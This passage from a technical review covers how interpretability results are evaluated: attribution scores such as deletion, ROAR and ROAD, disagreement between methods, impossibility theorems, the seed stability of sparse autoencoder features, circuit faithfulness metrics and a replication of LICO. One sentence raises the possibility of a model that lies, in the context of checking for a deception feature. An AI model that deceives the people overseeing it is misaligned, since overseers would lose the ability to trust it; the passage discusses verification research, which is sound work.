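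$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
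| Reverse deletion, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in the study was 0.48. In the simpler case of two methods and many images, $\alpha=(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the first method wins. A value of 0.48 would then mean that the first method wins on about 85% of images, 0.13 would mean 68%, and 0.04 would mean 60%. Over 10,000 images, even a 60% share establishes a clear winner on average, though the other method would still do better on 40% of them.

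The scores also agreed poorly with each other. Across images, the correlation between deletion and reverse deletion ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. These positive correlations indicate disagreement, because both scores measure the fall in output, which should be large in deletion and small in reverse deletion. Images with good results on one therefore tend to have bad results on the other, probably because the output falls easily on some images whichever pixels are removed. By the same reasoning, the slightly negative correlations between reverse deletion and the one-pixel score (−0.09 to −0.22) indicate weak agreement, although the paper counts them as a conflict.

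Tomsett and colleagues stress that their study, which used one network and one dataset, shows that scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) found that reliability can change with the dataset. They applied similar checks to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. They tested whether different methods' deletion scores rise and fall on the same inputs. The correlation was 0.821 on a table of wine measurements but low on MNIST.

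### Removing pixels and retraining

A more basic flaw of deletion is that the output may fall because the damaged image looks unfamiliar, not because it has lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

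Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds on this result:

1. Explain every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop than after random removal means that the method found informative pixels.

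Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on a toy problem with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, so that the 12 uninformative ones were removed first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly while only uninformative features were being removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

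The full experiment covered ImageNet and two other photograph collections, and used five networks for each altered dataset. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

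Whether the three basic methods do worse than random depends on how their attributions are ranked. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking them, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring does not change the order of absolute values, so the difference must come from how signs were treated or how the software combined the colour channels.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose a network relies entirely on $x_1$, and the data contain an identical feature $x_2$ that it ignores. A faithful explanation ranks $x_1$ first, but removing $x_1$ doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy because that network can use $x_2$. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. A high ROAR score is thus evidence about which features are informative in the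 data, and only indirectly about what the original network used.

### Information in the shape of the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another error that retraining introduces. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good method removes the object, but the hole it leaves also reveals the side. The retrained network can use the hole to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the method gets a bad score.

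Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels, $x'$ the filled image, and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines the accuracy after retraining. The benchmark is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term would offset the second, but it is zero if the network can recognise the mask in the filled image, which is easy when every removed pixel has the same colour.

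To see how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Their correction makes the removed pixels hard to see. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the pattern left by the averaging. The table gives the Spearman correlation between rankings of eight methods under different tests.

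| Rankings compared | Single fill colour | Neighbour-based fill |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and reverse deletion, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deletion and reverse deletion, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, deletion | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, reverse deletion | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. The resulting benchmark, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

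The new fill also changed the ranking, even though the network, images and attributions were the same. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients in the deletion test with retraining, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad moved from last place to first. The VarGrad version, one of the types that had excelled in Hooker and colleagues' study, dropped from second place to last.

However, two tests can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. They traced this to a bias toward blurry masks and found the same pattern in ROAD. This fits an earlier ROAR experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where Grad-CAM scored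 slightly better than a method with finer maps, and smoothing the finer maps closed the gap. Comparisons should therefore include a blurred version of each map to check whether smoothness explains the winner's lead.

### Disagreement between methods

If no score can settle which method is best, users have to decide what to do when two explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about this. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all (24) considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they looked for other signs of conflict:

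| What counts as disagreement | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 |
| Opposite signs for a top feature | 19 |
| A different order among the top features | 18 |
| A different order for particular features of interest | 16 |

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features for a loan decision are, in order, income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another's are debt (−), income (+) and savings (+). Feature agreement, the share of top features in common, is ⅔. Sign agreement, which also requires the same sign, is also ⅔. Rank agreement, which requires the same position, is 0.

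They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, using models from logistic regression to ResNet, and found that the methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey put the median Spearman correlation in these results below 0.5. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would trust. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

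These findings show that users encounter conflicts between methods and lack a way to resolve them. They do not show that any of the methods is wrong, because different methods can measure different things. For the linear model $f=3x_1+x_2$ at $(1,10)$, the gradient is $(3,1)$, which ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives $(3,10)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. Integrated Gradients with the average input $(0,9)$ as its baseline gives $(3,1)$. All three results are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, gradient times input compares the input with zero, and Integrated Gradients compares it with the average input.

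Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of representing absent features and a way of altering the input. They propose four steps for investigating one:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same class's logit, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they represent absent features.
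3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no difference that could explain it.

The protocol prevents many false alarms, but its principle is so strict that few pairs of methods could meet it. Even Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which disagree on $\min(x_1,x_2)$, do not share a path. The protocol also doesn't determine which explanation the data scientists in Krishna's study should use. They first have to decide whether they want to know about small changes, a comparison with a typical case, or something else.

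Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how much of the disagreement comes from baselines. They generated tabular data in which the outcome is the sum of one effect per feature, plus noise. They trained dense networks on this data and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases.

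When features were scaled to an average of zero, most methods agreed well with the ground truth and with each other. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ did not, and gradient times input did worse on non-linear effects. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

The experimental set-up favours this conclusion. When effects are additive, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same constant, which does not affect the correlation. The data also had no correlated features or interactions, the conditions under which methods with the same baseline can diverge. The finding is convincing for simple tabular data, but it may not hold for image networks.

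A second simulation in the same study tested only whether methods could identify which of 20 features affected the outcome at all. For linear effects, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which had failed the first test, were almost perfect. A method can thus be among the worst or the best on similar data, depending on what the test measures.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee

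*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods with two properties, completeness and linearity, cannot answer some questions. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, or its average output if there are several baselines. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

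Suppose a user wants to infer from such attributions how the model responds when one feature changes within a small range around its current value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around that value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with many piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

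Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Guessing "yes" with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ when the answer is yes and $1-p$ when it is no. These two probabilities add up to 1, and no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

For example, if a function $f$ has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be $f(1)-f(0)$, regardless of how $f$ behaves near 1.

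| Function | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $2x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $2x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 1 | No change |
| $2x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0 | Output falls |

A feature can have a positive attribution even when raising it does not raise the output, and a zero attribution even when the model uses it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

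The theorem is about guarantees for every model in the class, so it does not show how often real networks behave like the last three rows. In the paper's experiments on eight datasets, the same methods also failed on average. The paper does not claim that the attributions are wrong as comparisons with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey read the theorem more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can have a few reasonable properties at once, but the theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the right answer in all four rows if the change is small enough.

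The attributions do reveal a linear model's behaviour. For any model, the user can change the feature, for example by erasing the hospital's mark from an X-ray, and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that such repeated queries can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has stated the question precisely.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features, so a user who suspects strong interactions can try those instead.

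### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data in which they know the important features. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) drew T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on 64×64-pixel backgrounds of random noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs. In the simplest task, the shape determines the class and always appears in the same place. In others, the shape darkens or lightens the background instead of being added to it, moves and rotates, or determines the class only in combination with a second shape.

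The study tested 16 methods on a linear model, a dense network and a small convolutional network, each with at least 80% accuracy. One score was the share of the total attribution that fell on the shapes. No method was best overall. On smoothed noise, an edge detector beat nearly all of them when the shapes moved or worked in combination. Explanation quality also varied widely between architectures on the same task.

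The smoothed backgrounds are difficult because they contain suppressors, features that are unrelated to the class but help the model remove noise. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the same noise alone. The model $x_1-x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. Clark and colleagues count any attribution to $x_2$ as an error because $x_2$ alone contains no information about the class. But changing $x_2$ changes the model's output, so a faithful explanation must include it. Because the benchmark's known answers describe the data rather than the network, they suit a researcher studying a disease better than an engineer debugging a model.

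There is little evidence that success on such benchmarks predicts success on deep networks trained on natural data. Tomsett and colleagues tried a similar approach in early experiments, using images generated by simple rules. They could obtain known answers only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate what happened with more complex models and datasets. They warn of this in a footnote but give no figures.

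Clark and colleagues report similar results. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to handle suppressors, did well on the linear task but worse when the shapes moved. If a ranking does not carry over from one block-shape task to another, there is little reason to expect it to hold for ResNet-50. The largest network in the study had only four convolutional layers. Clark and colleagues also caution that the benchmark may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that would work in practice.

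A closer test is to plant a known cue in the real data and train the real architecture on it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who insert a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks that word near the top. Verifying that the model relies on the word ensures that the known answer describes the network and not only the data. A method that misses the planted word is unlikely to be reliable on that network, because the word is easier to find than most natural evidence, which may be spread over many words or pixels. For the same reason, a method may find the word and still miss subtler cues.

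## Applying the same checks to circuits and learned features in language models

Attribution methods score the inputs to a network. Mechanistic interpretability, which mostly studies language models, instead looks for the internal parts that produce a behaviour. Researchers have begun to test its results the way they test attribution heatmaps, by changing the random seed, changing the settings, or using a network with random weights.

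A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Its nodes are usually attention heads and dense blocks, and its edges are the connections between them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the first network's activations into candidate features. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The autoencoder therefore rewrites the activation vector $x$ as a longer list $z$, in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

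$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}.$$

In the original version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where the second term keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. The TopK version drops this term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $z$ is a learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate the feature and gives it a label, such as "legal citations".

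### Autoencoders trained from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

Two autoencoders can learn the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold is far above chance, since the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15.

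Only 42% of the features were shared. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one autoencoder. Larger dictionaries (sets of learned features) overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in an automatic test, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains one autoencoder can therefore miss features that another run would have found.

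Reusing a seed can hide the problem. An earlier study found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that all the autoencoders had started from the same seed, so the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### What the unstable features have in common

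Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because this test compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary.

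The unstable features mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Labels for unstable features mentioned substrings more often than labels for stable ones did (39% against 11%), and phrases less often.

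A feature can fail to recur even when the information it carries does. Suppose one autoencoder learns the three directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above ⅔ with any feature in the other, so the test finds no shared features. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same pattern in GPT-2. The unstable features were concentrated in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and the main directions of that subspace in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well.

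They then built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features recurred in almost every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though other causes may contribute in real models.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, carried the randomisation test for saliency maps over to autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each:

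- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- the model with new random weights of the same overall size, either with or without its trained word embeddings
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector

A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used the label to judge which highlighted words activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider for the smallest model.

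The control suggests why random models score well. In a random transformer, the word "lion" still starts from the same vector each time, so a feature can respond to that word alone and receive an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. They conclude that a high average label score cannot show that autoencoders learn something from training, without claiming that the autoencoders learn nothing.

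Whether features recurred across seeds distinguished trained models from random ones better than label scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the labels could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Other versions froze the encoder or the decoder. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones.

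| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Good scores on the first three measures are therefore compatible with directions that depend largely on the seed.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered those features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

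When all the features in the artificial data were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each token. But the two were almost equally stable in Gerasimov's tests on GPT-2, so the size of the difference may be specific to the artificial data.

### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

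To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the activations outside it, which they call ablation, and check whether the model still behaves as before. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its faithfulness score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that survives:

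$$\frac{F_{right}-F_{wrong}}{M_{right}-M_{wrong}}\times100,$$

where $M$ is a logit of the full model and $F$ the same logit after the ablation. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, reported 87%.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the faithfulness test. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

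| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Insert activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average activations | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

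The last change affects only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Prompts on which the full model has almost no preference can produce very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

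A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same combination of choices about how to replace activations. In most cases no choice is clearly correct, because the replacement value partly defines the task, much as a baseline does for Integrated Gradients. For example, when a model must complete a sentence with the right name, replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that the sentence calls for a name. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model picks between the names.

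Tiny transformers with known programs show more clearly how a circuit depends on what replaces the original activations. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit if its activations are replaced with zeros, which destroy the position information, but not if they are replaced with activations from another input, which preserve it. An earlier study tested three automatic search methods that inserted activations from other inputs, but judged them against the circuit defined using zeros, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of replacement for the search and the reference circuit, and made all three methods work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

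### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed, many explanations may pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. XOR itself can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

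To distinguish candidate algorithms, researchers take an intermediate value computed for one input and copy it into the calculation for another. They do this in both the algorithm and the network, then check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

In this experiment, one trained model has several explanations, unlike the Rashomon effect, in which different models perform equally well. The experiment shows that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only explanation, even in a tiny network. It cannot show how often this happens in a language model, because nobody can list all the circuits in one.

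### Variance in circuit discovery

Automatic methods find circuits by scoring every connection. The exact score is how much the output changes when the connection's value is replaced with its value on an altered prompt. Computing this requires separate runs for every connection, so researchers approximate the score with edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. A later version averages the gradient along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. The methods then average the scores over many prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores.

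Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits vary on three language tasks, including the one with John and Mary, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They drew 100 datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit using each. They also reworded prompts, changed the alterations and varied the method's settings.

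The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. The exact scores, calculated for GPT-2 on one task, already varied, and the gradient approximations added more variation. Variation in exact scores is not necessarily a fault, because a connection may matter for some sentences and not for others. A single circuit for the whole task would miss that difference.

Selecting the top connections can turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. Suppose two datasets produce circuits of 100 connections each. If the circuits share 90 connections and differ in the other ten because of near-tied scores, their Jaccard index is 90/110, or 0.82. If they share 50, it is 50/150, or 0.33. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the prompts and reporting the circuit's stability along with its faithfulness.

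### Larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used circuit analysis to study how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The usual techniques worked at that size and identified the attention heads involved. The researchers proposed that these heads partly represent an answer's position in the list, but this only partially explained the heads' behaviour when random labels replaced the usual letters.

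Later work on large models relies more on learned features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced chains of these features through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a new random seed changes the features, it could also change the chains.

Reproducibility tests have used much smaller models. The largest models in the autoencoder studies above have about 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the variance study of circuits has 1 billion. The overlap between autoencoders fell as dictionaries grew, so good agreement on a small model is weak evidence of agreement on a large one.

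### Statistical safeguards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a very large number of brain locations without correcting for the number of tests.

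Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT. They ran 300 film reviews through a version with random weights and found several patterns of activation that correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on these activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The classifier might still beat chance after correcting for multiple tests, because random weights can preserve real information about the words in a review.

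One proposed check is to compare the trained network with randomised ones. For example, a researcher could apply the same method to 19 random networks. By chance alone, the trained network would score higher than all of them 1 time in 20. For classifiers trained on activations, a version of this test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

They call this a very low bar, since beating a random network does not rule out other explanations of the trained one. More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which alternatives they are testing, report the uncertainty, and check whether the data could single out one explanation.

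### SHAP on learned features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 such features of GPT-2, then scored the features with SHAP and other methods. To check the scores, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its output toward "wonderful" or "awful".

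For a small neural classifier, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-times-input method agreed moderately to strongly with one another, with Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But they agreed much less with the measured effects. The table covers all 116 features that passed the study's filters.

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
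|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two values of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both came from changing the feature at the last word. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed it at every word, no result for this classifier was significant.

They also repeated a smaller version of the test with ten seeds, drawing 20 of the 116 features each time without retraining the autoencoder. The replication mainly shows how misleading one small draw can be. For SHAP on a linear classifier, the first draw gave a correlation of −0.08 with the size of the effect, but the average over ten draws was 0.26. After correction, none of the 80 tests for the linear classifier or the 70 for the neural one was significant. This does not show that the true correlation is zero, because with 20 features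 a correlation must be about 0.45 to be significant even in a single uncorrected test.

SHAP explained the classifier, while the experiment changed GPT-2. A classifier can use information that GPT-2 does not use, so SHAP may have described the classifier correctly despite the poor match. But the mismatch shows that even when attribution methods agree, researchers still need to change a feature and measure the result.

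### Different features can still be useful

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a set of learned features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a list of the model's true features. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour only needs a feature that works on the deployed model, even if another run would have divided the activations differently. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position on circuits, in which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it.

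This defence does not cover claims that a list of features is complete. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify, for instance, that it will never lie. If a third of the features in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, failing to find a deception feature in a single run is weak evidence that the model has none.

### Improving agreement

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of $k$. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect.

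| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this table, better reconstruction goes with lower stability. JumpReLU may be a good compromise because it reconstructs nearly as well as TopK and has about a third as many unstable features.

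More training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK autoencoders on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction would stop training far too early.

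More training data alone may not make all learned features stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge if the training objective has a single best set of features and training finds it, but neither condition is certain in practice.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several separately trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining feature recurred. They then initialized a new autoencoder of the usual size with the most frequent features and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, and most of its features were stable.

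The method requires several training runs, and further training made some features less reproducible again. The method also discards features that only one run found, so someone looking for a rare behaviour should keep the full pool and record how often each feature recurred.

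## Repeating a published study and reporting a new one

In a replication, outside researchers repeat the experiment behind a published claim, using the original code and data if they can get them, and check whether they reach the same conclusion. People who have tried this with interpretability papers have run into missing code, wrong settings in the paper and heatmaps they could not reproduce.

### LICO and its missing code

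LICO, which Lei and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a way of training an image classifier so that saliency methods produce better maps of it. Ordinary training tells the network only which class is correct. LICO also draws on a text encoder, a network that turns each class name and some learned context words into vectors, and minimises

$$L=L_{CE}+\alpha L_{MM}+\beta L_{OT}.$$

$L_{CE}$ is the usual classification error. The manifold-matching term $L_{MM}$ is small when similarities between images in the classifier match similarities between their class descriptions in the text encoder. The optimal-transport term $L_{OT}$ pairs individual feature maps with individual words to minimize the total distance between them. Lei and colleagues reported that LICO improves both the maps and the accuracy, and that tasks with more classes benefit more.

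In *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*, Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) trained networks with and without LICO. They used three seeds per dataset, except for ImageNet, where they did a single run on a fifth of the dataset. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Without LICO | With LICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.9 ± 0.13 | 93.6 ± 0.29 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 87.3 ± 0.74 | 86.8 ± 1.58 |
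| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.1 ± 0.66 | 77.3 ± 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 images | 100 | 28.5 ± 0.39 | 18.6 ± 1.64 |
| ImageNet, 20% of images | 1,000 | 49.75 | 48.18 |

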